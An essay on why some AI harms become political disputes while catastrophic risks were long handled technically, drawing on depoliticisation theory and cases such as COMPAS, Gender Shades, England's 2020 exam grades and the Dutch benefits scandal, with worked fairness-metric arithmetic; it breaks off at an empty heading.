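# How AI harms become political: visible injuries, catastrophic risks and technical framing

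## What makes a risk political or technical

Governments handle the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) in different ways. Biased decisions about jobs and loans, and injuries to children who used chatbots, have led to open political fights, with lawsuits, bills and campaigns. Catastrophic risks, meaning possible events that cause mass deaths, loss of human control over AI or even human extinction, went to specialists. For years governments and AI companies dealt with these risks mainly through laboratory tests, numerical thresholds and expert reports. Catastrophic risk entered American party politics only in 2026.

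Visibility probably explains part of why some harms become political and others are treated as technical. On this account, people argue about harms they can see near home, in the lives of particular victims, and leave to experts the harms that are thinly spread or have not happened yet. But the account treats several separate properties of a harm as one, and a few well-known cases outside AI count against it. Whether it holds for AI also depends a good deal on what "political" means.

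### Measuring how political an issue is

An issue becomes politicised when it gains public attention, draws in more participants and divides them. In *Politicization compared*, the political scientist Michael Zürn found that researchers on national politics, the European Union and international institutions share this basic idea, although the three groups rarely engage with one another's work. Researchers can measure each part. They can measure salience, the attention that the public and politicians give an issue, by counting newspaper articles or parliamentary questions about it. The range of participants is wide when parties, unions and parents' groups have joined the officials and specialists who were involved at the start. Polarisation is the distance between the positions of opposing camps, usually political parties.

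These parts can vary independently. *Politicising immigration in times of crisis*, a study of newspaper coverage of 61 election campaigns in 15 European countries, scores politicisation as salience multiplied by polarisation and leaves out the range of participants. Under this formula, an issue that everybody mentions and nobody disputes sensibly scores zero, but very different issues can also get the same score. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that child safety online scores 0.9 for salience and 0.1 for polarisation, while a rule on how state agencies buy software scores 0.1 for salience and 0.9 for polarisation. Both products are 0.09, even though child safety would get wide coverage with little disagreement between parties, and the purchasing rule would be bitterly disputed but almost unknown to the public. For AI harms, it is safer to keep the two scores separate.

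Even the salience of a risk can differ by political camp. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage of AI risks across American outlets and found that right-leaning outlets gave most prominence to malicious actors and misuse, while left-leaning outlets gave most to socioeconomic and environmental risks. Outlets that emphasise different risks do not necessarily disagree about them, but a single national figure for salience would miss the difference in emphasis.

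### How a decision leaves open dispute

Depoliticisation moves a decision, or the talk about it, out of open political dispute. Colin Hay, a British political scientist, gave an influential account of this process in his 2007 book *Why We Hate Politics*. According to openDemocracy's review of the book, Hay thinks politics exists wherever people face a genuine collective choice. In his account, an issue starts in the realm of necessity, where people take it for fate and see nothing to decide. It can then move into private life, then into public debate, and finally into government. Depoliticisation moves it back through these stages. For instance, when a government leaves environmental damage to the choices of individual shoppers, it turns a matter for the state into a private one. When a job applicant puts a rejection by software down to bad luck, the rejection is still in the realm of necessity.

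Hay's account is better at describing where an issue is than at explaining why it moved. *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism* objects that Hay traces depoliticisation to what voters, journalists and politicians believe, and leaves out the ideology and power relations that produced those beliefs. A more practical difficulty is that an issue can be in government without being politicised, as catastrophic risk was for several years. A state institute that tests AI models belongs at the governmental end of Hay's scale because the state has taken the matter up, but if few people have heard of the institute and no party objects to it, salience and polarisation are both low.

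Peter Burnham, whose work on British economic policy started much of the literature on depoliticisation, defined it as "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making". *Depoliticisation* (Flinders and Buller, 2006) groups the ways of doing this into three tactics.

Ministers can use an institutional tactic to depoliticise a decision, handing it to an independent body. The standard example is the central bank, to which most capitalist states gave control of monetary policy in the 1990s. A rule-based tactic ties the decision to a formula instead, as Britain's Labour government did with its "golden rule" on public finances. The AI counterpart would be a fixed level of capability above which a developer must add safeguards. Such rules bind less than they appear to. Wamsley (2025) points out in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation* that British politicians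 frequently break or adjust their fiscal rules, yet the rules remain central to fiscal policy.

The remaining tactic is preference-shaping, which means persuading people that no choice exists. Centrist governments of the 1990s and 2000s did this when they presented global markets as an inescapable constraint. Talk about AI closely resembles this. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines public statements by influential technology commentators and finds assumptions about time that leave less room for democratic intervention. Yet it also describes AI as undergoing politicisation. The two findings are compatible if we distinguish salience from choice, since people can discuss a technology widely while coming to regard its course as settled.

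None of these tactics removes politics. Flinders and Buller called the process "arena-shifting" because somebody still decides what the independent body may examine or where the threshold lies, but with fewer people watching. People other than ministers can do this too. Policy & Politics' *Rethinking Depoliticisation* criticises the earlier research for concentrating on ministers and neglecting actors outside the state. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives a commercial example, the blocking of online advertisements. Between 2006 and 2011, users and volunteers could argue over what the shared filter lists should block. By 2019–2024, Google and the advertising industry had settled much of this through industry standards and Manifest V3, Google's technical rules for browser extensions. This turned a question about who controls a web page into one about software specifications. It is an example of technical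 framing, which means presenting a problem as one of measurement or engineering that experts can settle.

According to the same work, how well individuals fare and how well they can organise vary independently. People may do quite well under a technical arrangement and still have lost the means to challenge it. A depoliticised decision is therefore not necessarily a bad one. It is not necessarily permanent either. Wamsley describes how parties of the populist left and the nationalist right gained ground by reopening questions that governments had given to technocrats.

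### Security as another exit

Catastrophic risk can also leave ordinary politics through securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat that justifies handling it outside the normal rules. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes its steps. Someone with authority declares that something with a claim to survival, such as a state or a people, faces an existential threat. This declaration is only a "securitising move", which succeeds if the relevant audience, which may be the public or other members of the elite, accepts both the threat and the need for emergency measures.

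Depoliticisation usually works by making an issue dull, while securitisation draws attention to the issue and narrows disagreement by making dissent look reckless. Buzan and his colleagues distrusted securitisation for that reason and generally preferred to return issues to normal politics. Some critics reply that a danger such as climate change is grave enough to deserve emergency treatment. The same argument could be made about human extinction, which is a literal threat to survival.

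The British case shows how partial securitisation can be. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release of 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle claimed no emergency powers and said the institute's work would not change, so he adopted the vocabulary of securitisation but little of its substance. Ten days later, in a ministerial statement, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, partly through a programme funding "socio-technical solutions". Fraud and child abuse have identifiable victims, but discrimination often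 does too, so visibility cannot explain why the government grouped fraud and abuse with biological weapons and sent bias to another programme.

Security language can also become procedural. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) mapped which terms occur near each other in official AI texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They scored each term by how well it connects to other well-connected terms. In the EU texts, the highest-scoring terms were "conformity assessment" (0.455), a check that a product meets legal requirements, and "notified body" (0.451), an organisation that carries out such checks. In the American texts, "safety" was most closely associated with "robustness" and "reliability". Guo and Zhang conclude that each government translated a shared sense of threat into its own administrative routine. But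 laws and official frameworks use many procedural words whatever their subject, so the result is better evidence of how officials write than of how the public argues.

### Shared goals and opposed goals

Parties can agree on an issue that gets a lot of public attention. On a valence issue, such as crime, nearly everyone shares the goal and parties compete over who will deliver it. On a position issue, the parties want different outcomes. Protecting children from chatbots has so far looked like a valence issue in the United States, while bias in automated decisions has become a position issue.

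Valence issues are easily framed as technical because everyone shares the goal and only the means are left to discuss. In 1962 the Swedish sociologist Ulf Himmelstrand complained that politics was becoming "a dull, technical discussion about means for promoting goals questioned by none" (quoted in *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism*). But the means always burden somebody. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studied early AI laws in American states and found that the parties agreed more easily while proposals were soft, but that agreement gave way to disputes as legislators turned to stronger tools. "Safe AI" may likewise stop being a valence issue once someone proposes a licence or a ban.

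The distinction also clarifies a common complaint about politicisation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) listed politicisation among the things that could damage discussion of existential risk from AI, meaning that arguments might become tied to political ideologies. This describes only polarisation, and someone who fears it can still want far more public attention and many more participants.

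### Three properties inside one claim

*Politicising immigration in times of crisis* uses "visibility" to mean salience, and in that sense the claim that visible harms become political is close to true by definition. The claim is worth testing only if a harm's visibility does not depend on press coverage. Here, a visible harm is one that has occurred and can be shown to have hurt particular people. A diffuse harm is spread so thinly over people or time that few victims can tell it has affected them. Whether a harm has happened, whether its victims are identifiable and how large it could be are separate questions, as some cases show.

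| Harm | Has it happened? | Can victims be identified? | How large could it be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot contributes to a child's injury | Yes | Yes | Grave for one family, and repeatable |
| Scoring software slightly lowers one group's chance of a loan | Yes | Seldom, without statistics on the whole group | Small for each applicant, large in total |
| A firm plans to replace a particular office's staff with AI | Not yet | Yes, in advance | Limited to that office |
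| Humans lose control of advanced AI | No | No, since it could be anyone | Up to extinction |

Diffuse and catastrophic harms both lack a victim who can come forward today, but they have little else in common here, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. The loan applicants have already lost something without knowing it, while many people may know about the danger of loss of control, which has not yet hurt anyone.

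The testable claim is that an issue becomes more salient and polarised, and draws in a wider range of participants, once a harm has happened and particular people can show that it hurt them. If either condition is missing, salience and polarisation stay low, participation stays narrow and specialists keep control of the decision, however large the harm could be.

Visible, nearby harms are not always the ones that become political, even outside AI. Critical Legal Thinking notes that far more people die in traffic accidents than in terrorist attacks, yet most societies accept road deaths as a given and treat terrorism as a supreme threat. Road deaths are visible harms with identifiable victims. Climate change is a very diffuse harm, yet *ARCHES* cites it as an issue on which belief closely follows party. Hungary and Poland were not main destinations in Europe's migration crisis, but immigration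 was highly salient and polarised in their latest campaigns covered by the immigration study, which identifies the radical right as the driving force across Europe. These cases don't rule out a tendency for visible, nearby harms to become political, and that tendency could be stronger for a new technology on which parties have no settled views.

If visible injuries tend to make a risk political, documented injuries should come before the risk attracts attention and new participants, rather than being found later by campaigners looking for them. The same kind of harm should be more contested where the law lets victims discover what happened to them than where the harm stays hidden. In experiments, a named victim should move people more than a statistic describing equal damage. Catastrophic risks should attract little political conflict until an accident hurts someone.

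Other findings would count against it, such as a harm with many known victims that technical bodies handled for years without much public argument. So would a pair of equally visible harms of which only one divided the parties. Bias and injuries to children may prove to be such a pair. In that case, visibility might still explain attention, but not polarisation. Jacobson and colleagues offer a rival explanation for such a pair, in which division depends on how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part and which existing policy field the issue falls under.

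The strongest evidence against the claim that visible injuries make a risk political would be a catastrophic risk that became a party issue without a catastrophe. Whether the events of 2026 count as such evidence depends on their order. If party leaders took sides first and their supporters followed, with no new victims in between, visibility was not the cause. If near misses or existing grievances about AI came first, a weaker version of the claim could still hold.

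## How a hidden harm becomes a public grievance

When a bank refuses someone a loan, she doesn't see the applicants with similar incomes whom it accepted, so she can't tell whether the software treated people like her worse or she was simply a poor risk. A parent who loses a state benefit is in much the same position. Somebody has to collect and compare many such decisions before a pattern appears, so whether a harm becomes visible depends partly on whether people have the records, time and money to do that.

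### Naming, blaming and claiming

The standard description of this process comes from the sociology of law. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes how an injury that the victim has not noticed can become a dispute through naming, blaming and claiming. Naming means recognising that an experience has been injurious. Blaming means attributing the injury to the fault of a person or organisation. Claiming means asking that party for a remedy, and if the party refuses or stalls, there is a dispute. Shipyard workers, for example, long took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of installing insulation. They named the injury when they began to see this as a disease, blamed someone when they held their employer or the asbestos manufacturer responsible, and claimed when they asked for compensation.

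Most injuries never get that far, and most of those that drop out do so early. People who blame themselves are less likely to complain, or even to see the experience as an injury. A grievance also requires somebody to be at fault, so complaints about the weather or inflation don't count.

Felstiner and colleagues also suggest how a researcher could detect injuries that the victims haven't noticed. Suppose 30% of people exposed to a given level of radiation will develop cancer, but only 10% of one exposed group know they are ill. About a fifth of the group must then be ill without knowing it, although the researcher can't tell from these figures which people they are. Statistical evidence of bias in software can likewise show that people have been harmed without identifying them.

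A successful claim can make an issue less political. A woman won damages after Chicago police strip-searched her during a routine traffic stop. Felstiner and colleagues argue that her lawsuit turned a collective grievance about police practice into an individual one. The grievance became collective again when she described her victory on television and hundreds of women phoned the station with similar stories.

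The American political scientist Deborah Stone studied blaming on the scale of whole societies. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, an article in Political Science Quarterly (1989), she argued that a bad condition becomes a public problem once people stop putting it down to fate and start to see it as something that humans caused and could change. A causal story is an account that makes this case or resists it. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, lists Stone's four types:

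- **Accidental:** nobody is at fault, as with a hurricane.
- **Intentional:** somebody knowingly caused the harm, like a company that chose profit over controlling its pollution.
- **Inadvertent:** somebody acted on purpose but did not foresee the damage.
- **Mechanical:** people set up a machine or routine, which then produces the harm without anyone deciding the particular case.

Harms from software are easy to explain as the work of a machine that people set up, which leaves room to argue about how much those people are to blame.

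### COMPAS: a pattern in court records

In 2014 Eric Holder, then US attorney general, warned that scores predicting whether a defendant would reoffend might be bringing bias into the courts. He asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them, but it did not, so journalists at ProPublica did. *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, examined COMPAS, a risk score sold by Northpointe.

Defendants could hardly have discovered for themselves whether COMPAS made different mistakes about black and white defendants. Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, first heard of his COMPAS score at his sentencing hearing. The judge cited it, threw out a plea deal for a year in jail and gave him two years in prison. On appeal the judge cut the sentence to 18 months, and said he would probably have given that sentence originally without the score. Zilly could name his own injury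 and even got a remedy, but nothing in his file could have told him whether the mistakes differed by race.

Checking whether COMPAS scores were racially biased required the scores, race and later arrests of thousands of people. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They matched these by name and date of birth to around 80,000 court records, and added jail records. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants as medium or high risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. The reporters never saw Northpointe's exact calculations, which the company treats as proprietary, but they didn't need them because they could compare the scores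 with later arrests.

The harm had been measurable for years, but when New York State evaluated COMPAS on more than 16,000 people on probation, it did not check for racial differences. ProPublica made that comparison and illustrated it with two people. Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old who had picked up a child's bicycle, scored 8 out of 10 for risk, while Vernon Prater, a white man with armed robbery convictions, scored 3. Only Prater reoffended. A pair of cases like this makes a statistic easy to grasp, but it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

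Northpointe rejected the analysis, and the argument soon turned to which error rate a fair score should equalise. Campaigners could still use the finding, and within two weeks the Equal Justice Initiative's *Risk Assessments Biased Against African Americans, Study Finds* (2016) was publicising it. Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin prisoner, was already arguing in court that the use of his score violated due process, but in July 2016 the state's supreme court ruled against him and let judges continue using such scores, with written warnings attached.

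### Gender Shades: an audit without a complainant

The next case began without a complainant. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. Existing test sets were poorly suited to revealing problems in classifying darker-skinned women because they included so few. In one US government set, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people pictured. The researchers therefore built their own set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels.

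| Error rate (%) | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A company could have cited the figures in the "Everyone" column as evidence that its product was ready for sale. Yet every program shows a gap of at least 8 percentage points between women and men, and between darker and lighter faces. The largest gap, 34.4 points in IBM's program, appears only when the results are split by both sex and skin type. The disparities remained when Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African photographs alone, so differences in picture quality between countries cannot fully explain them.

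The audit made it easy to assign blame because it named the vendors. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the three companies again and found that all of them had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women. The original audit did not show that any woman had been harmed because a program mislabelled her. It linked the defect to injury by warning that police use face recognition and could accuse the wrong person, but recognising a face is a different task from guessing its sex. So the companies changed their products because of a demonstrated defect and plausible future victims. This is some evidence against the claim that a harm must hurt identifiable people before it becomes a public grievance, though a product change is much less significant than a conflict between political parties.

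### England's exam grades: a comparison for every pupil

In 2020 the pandemic forced England to cancel its school exams, and the regulator, Ofqual, had to award grades another way. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* describes the inputs that the British grading models shared: teachers' predicted grades, teachers' rankings of their pupils, and past results. England's model lowered the grades of strong pupils whose schools had no history of high grades, according to Monckton Chambers' *Challenge to Ofqual’s exam algorithm*. For groups of five or fewer, Ofqual used the teachers' grades unchanged, which favoured private schools.

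Members of Parliament suspected a problem before any pupil had a grade. In July, Tes' *MPs warn of 2020 GCSE and A-level grading bias* (2020) reported that the education committee feared bias against disadvantaged and ethnic-minority pupils and wanted Ofqual to publish the model immediately. Ofqual refused. HEPI's *A-Levels 2020* (2020) recounts the chief regulator's explanation that schools could have used the model to work out their grades early. This was a respectable reason, but the secrecy meant the committee could warn only of a possible injury. Tes later reported that the model's predictive accuracy was about 60%, which Ofqual had not told the committee.

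Results for A-levels, the exams that decide university entry, came out on 13 August. Ofqual had lowered 39.1% of the grades that teachers had predicted, Research Professional News (2020) reported. Each pupil could now compare the teacher's grade with the model's, without needing a statistician. The campaign group Foxglove had already told pupils whom to blame in a press release on 12 August, headed "Grade the student, not the school", which Statewatch's *UK legal action threatened over algorithm used to grade teenagers exams* (2020) reproduces. The claimant in the threatened legal action was Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old from a London state school. His lawyers sent a formal letter on 14 August, and the government dropped the algorithm on 17 August, according to Leigh Day's *Government announces u-turn over A-level grading* (2020).

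The two sides gave different accounts of the cause. Ofqual had chosen the algorithm from 12 approaches it tested, but Boris Johnson, the prime minister, later blamed a "mutant algorithm", as though the software had gone wrong by itself.

A lowered grade did not prove an injustice, however, because teachers may have been too generous. Ofqual calculated that without adjustment the share of top grades would have risen from 7.7% to 13.9%. Restoring the teachers' grades therefore probably harmed people in other years, whose top grades would now count for less. That harm was spread across many people, who could not point to two different grades as evidence of it. In *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models*, the Office for Statistics Regulation also worried that the episode had made public bodies less willing to use statistical models for fear of a backlash.

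### The Dutch benefits scandal: letters to one family at a time

Dutch parents knew that something had happened to them, but it still took years to become a national scandal. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. It often demanded tens of thousands of euros back, sometimes over an error as small as a missing signature. Each family received its own letter and could easily assume that it had filled in a form wrongly.

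A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed that the tax authority had stopped payments to many families who used the same childminding agency, which gave her a group of cases to compare. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of these families. Reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, together with the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, then pressed the government for documents. Only in July 2020 did the Dutch data protection authority find that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality unlawfully, including in the system that scored applications for risk.

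A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament itself and the administrative courts. Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. Repayment rules caused much of the harm, because they required families to repay everything for small mistakes. The risk scores only helped to select families for scrutiny, although people often describe the affair as an algorithm scandal.

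The Dutch case is the only one that victims clearly started. Holder suspected bias two years before anyone documented it in COMPAS, Buolamwini and Gebru went looking for a gap, and English MPs gave their warning a month before results day. It therefore seems more likely that a little expert or official attention comes first and helps to make a harm visible, and that visibility then draws much wider attention. The committee's complaint was refused in July, but in August the government changed its policy within four days in response to much the same complaint.

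### Which AI harms reach the news

Reporters were central to two of the four cases, so it matters which harms they choose to cover. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles that mentioned negative effects of AI, published by 157 news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The language model GPT-4o extracted the harms and sorted them into categories. The category shares add up to more than 100% because an article can mention several harms.

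| Category of harm | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

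Allaham and colleagues conclude that the news media care more about tangible present risks than about superintelligence. The table supports this only in part. Many articles about job losses are forecasts, so the societal category mixes actual harms with predicted ones. The content safety category covers some of the most identifiable victims of AI, such as women in sexual deepfakes, yet it got barely more coverage than existential risk. If identifiable victims were enough to attract reporters, that gap should be much wider.

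The sample is also limited because it leaves out paywalled articles, articles in other languages and all of Latin America. The researchers sorted 1,060 harms by hand and found that GPT-4o had put 14.6% of them in a plainly wrong category. The difference between societal and existential coverage is far too big for such errors to explain, but smaller differences deserve caution. For instance, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1% of articles and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%.

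### Where the sequence breaks

An injury can drop out at any stage, and catastrophic risk runs into all the obstacles that slowed these cases.

Secrecy is probably the easiest obstacle to overcome. ProPublica got its data because a public office held the scores and had to release them under state law. But much of the evidence about dangerous AI capabilities comes from tests that companies run on their own models, and open-records laws generally don't cover private firms. Companies may also have a better excuse for secrecy than Ofqual had, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could itself be dangerous. Still, legislatures can require companies to disclose this evidence, and employees can leak it.

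The lack of a comparison group is a more fundamental problem. Every successful case rested on a comparison, whether between black and white defendants or between a teacher's grade and a model's. Nobody can compare a hundred civilisations that built advanced AI with a hundred that did not. Researchers can test whether one model deceives its users more often than another and, as in the Gender Shades audit, look for a defect before there is a victim. But Buolamwini and Gebru had a label for every photograph and could count the mistakes. Linking a model's behaviour in a test to the death of millions requires a forecast, and people who distrust the forecaster can reasonably reject it.

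Blame is harder to place when a harm has many causes. A catastrophe might involve a developer, a careless customer, a government that failed to regulate and rivals who made everyone hurry. If people come to see AI development as a race that nobody controls, they will see its harms as accidents, and complaining about them will be like complaining about inflation. The Dutch case suggests that having many parties to blame is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the inquiry blamed four institutions and the government still fell. Blame may even be fairly simple to place before a disaster, because only a few companies build the most advanced models. Some of their leaders have warned of extinction, so they would find it hard to claim later that nobody could have known.

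The hardest obstacle to overcome is that there are no identifiable victims yet. Parents who sue over a chatbot can point to a child, but nobody can show today that loss of control over AI has injured them. Some of those who would suffer are not yet born, and after an extinction nobody would be left to claim anything. Other people have to speak for them in advance and present exposure to the danger as the wrong. People living downwind of a nuclear test can reasonably complain before any of them falls ill, provided they know about the fallout and believe that it causes cancer. With AI, the two sides disagree about whether the technology poses such a danger.

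## How technical framing turns a dispute into a measurement

Technical framing can take a grievance about AI back out of politics, often in four steps. First, someone restates the grievance as a property of a system, such as bias in a model. Second, someone picks a metric for that property. Third, specialists take over setting the metric and its limits. Fourth, officials treat the question as closed once a company complies. Nobody has to plan the sequence, and each step can be reasonable by itself.

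### Restating the grievance

Franciska Manuputty, a single mother, was one of the parents the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud. Alrawi (2025), in *Regulating AI without the people*, recounts that the authority ordered her to repay €30,000, and she came to rely on food banks and faced eviction. She spoke of neglect and losing her dignity.

An engineer can't do much with that complaint. The claim that the authority's risk model selects too many families with a second nationality is far more useful, because an engineer can test it on thousands of files and correct the model. But this restatement leaves out a good deal, including the harsh repayment rules, which were not part of the model. Even with a perfectly unbiased model, the authority would still have ruined families, although the mix of families would have been fairer.

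Restating a grievance in technical terms can also change whose wishes count. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the German standards institute DIN, is a draft European standard for managing bias. Its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The provider is the company that develops a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a bank. An applicant whom the bank turns down is neither. This part of the scope therefore depends on what the provider and deployer want, though the standard may well cover other kinds of bias, and discrimination law protects the applicant whatever the specification contains.

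Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, finds a similar problem in the word "risk". Officials must judge an outcome undesirable before they can call it a risk, and they must compare things as different as poverty and the loss of species before they can rank risks. Those judgements are open to argument, but a table of risk levels doesn't show them.

### Choosing the metric

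Suppose courts use a score to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend, and apply it to two groups of 1,000 people (the numbers are invented). In group A, 500 people will reoffend, and in group B, 200 will. In each group, the score flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags will reoffend. By these two measures, the score looks even-handed.

In group A, the score correctly flags 400 of the 500 reoffenders. Those 400 are 80% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in total. The other 100 are wrongly flagged, which is 20% of the 500 people in the group who will not reoffend. In group B, the score flags 200 people, of whom 160 are reoffenders. The other 40 are 5% of the group's 800 non-reoffenders. Someone who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B.

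Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the identity behind this result:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score wrongly flags, and p is the share of the group who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The identity gives an FPR of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. Only the first factor differs, so the whole gap comes from the groups' different reoffending rates.

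The identity follows from counting and doesn't depend on any theory about courts or race. The correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the wrong flags as a share of the group, and dividing by 1 − p gives them as a share of the non-reoffenders. So if two groups reoffend at different rates, a score with equal PPVs and equal false negative rates must have unequal false positive rates. Better code can reduce the errors, but the false positive rates will still differ unless the score never flags anybody wrongly.

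Chouldechova lists three ways to tune a score, each of which equalises two of the rates and lets the other differ. Applied to the invented example, they look like this (group A's figure comes first):

| What the courts equalise | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed | Flagged people who reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and false negatives | 20% and 5% | 20% and 20% | 80% and 80% |
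| PPV and false positives | 5% and 5% | 80% and 20% | 80% and 80% |
| False positives and false negatives | 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% | 80% and 50% |

Equalising PPV and false positives means 75 fewer people in group A are wrongly flagged, but the score then misses 300 more reoffenders in that group. Equalising both error rates in the way shown helps nobody in group A and wrongly flags another 120 people in group B. A flag would also mean an 80% chance of reoffending in one group and a 50% chance in the other, which would give judges a reason to treat flagged people differently depending on their group.

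The calculation shows the consequences of each option, but not which option to choose. That depends on how bad it is to punish someone more harshly for a crime he was never going to commit, compared with missing someone who will commit one. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a wrong flag. Anyone who accepts those figures will refuse to miss four reoffenders to spare one person a wrong flag, while someone who thinks a wrong flag is more than four times as bad as a missed reoffender will accept that trade. More data could narrow disagreement about the consequences, but not about how much a person's liberty should count.

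The dispute over the COMPAS risk score involved the same conflict. ProPublica accused the score of racial bias because its error rates differed by race, while Northpointe, the vendor, showed that a high score was about equally reliable (similar PPV) for black and white defendants. Both sets of figures were correct. In the Florida data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal PPV made some gap in the error rates unavoidable. Chouldechova calculated that lowering black defendants' false positive rate to that of white defendants, while keeping PPV equal, would mean missing about 70% of black reoffenders. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ, but she also called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

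Getting rid of the software would not avoid the choice. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that give a probability instead of a flag. They set three conditions: a given score should mean the same chance of reoffending in both groups, the average score among reoffenders should be the same in both groups, and so should the average among non-reoffenders. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at equal rates, and this applies to human judges as much as to algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly declined to recommend which condition to give up.

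The strongest objection to the whole exercise is that both proofs take the reoffending rates as given. The Florida data record arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova notes that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as non-reoffenders may have reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the reoffending rates of 51% and 39% partly measure policing. Choosing between fairness metrics does little for someone whose grievance is about policing, because all the metrics rely on police records.

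### How policy documents describe bias

Disputes of this kind seldom appear in official writing about AI. In *Power and politics in framing bias in Artificial Intelligence policy*, Ulnicane and Aden (2023) began with 49 documents by governments, international organisations, think tanks and consultancies in Europe and the United States, and closely read those that discussed bias in any detail. They found two framings. In the technical framing, bias comes from poor data or badly designed algorithms, improving them will fix it, and AI may even help remove the prejudices of human decision-makers. In the social framing, bias reflects history and unequal power, so fixing it would require changing who builds and controls AI.

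The two framings rest partly on two meanings of the word "bias". A statistician calls a sample biased when some people are more likely to be in it than others, whereas in ordinary speech bias means prejudice. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned in a 2017 report, one of the documents, that some people have a vested interest in keeping to the statistical meaning because it sounds neutral. Ulnicane and Aden also noticed that the documents contained hardly any concrete examples of AI removing bias, although several expressed hope that it could. Several documents named long-standing inequality as a cause of bias, but they contained hardly any proposals for dealing with it.

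Ulnicane and Aden's evidence supports the conclusion that policy writers readily named social causes of bias and then proposed remedies that mostly didn't address them. The evidence is more mixed for their broader claim that the technical framing is powerful. The documents also recommended new regulation, stronger legal rights, training and more diverse hiring, none of which repairs an algorithm. Ulnicane and Aden don't count how often each framing appears, and a single document can contain both. Most of the documents they quote date from 2016 to 2018, and they leave the question of which framing shaped what governments then did to later research.

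A government can also take AI out of dispute without measuring anything. Nathan Critch, a political scientist at the University of Birmingham, argues in *The UK's National AI Strategy* that the British government did this with the strategy it published in 2021. He analysed the language of the strategy and the reviews behind it, and found that they presented the spread of AI as inevitable, treated it as purely beneficial and promoted self-regulation by industry. In his account, academics, journalists and campaigners had already politicised the issue, and the strategy was part of the government's response. This is preference-shaping rather than technical framing, but the two work well together because if AI is coming anyway, the only thing left to discuss is how to manage it, which requires metrics.

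### Who sets the metric in the European Union

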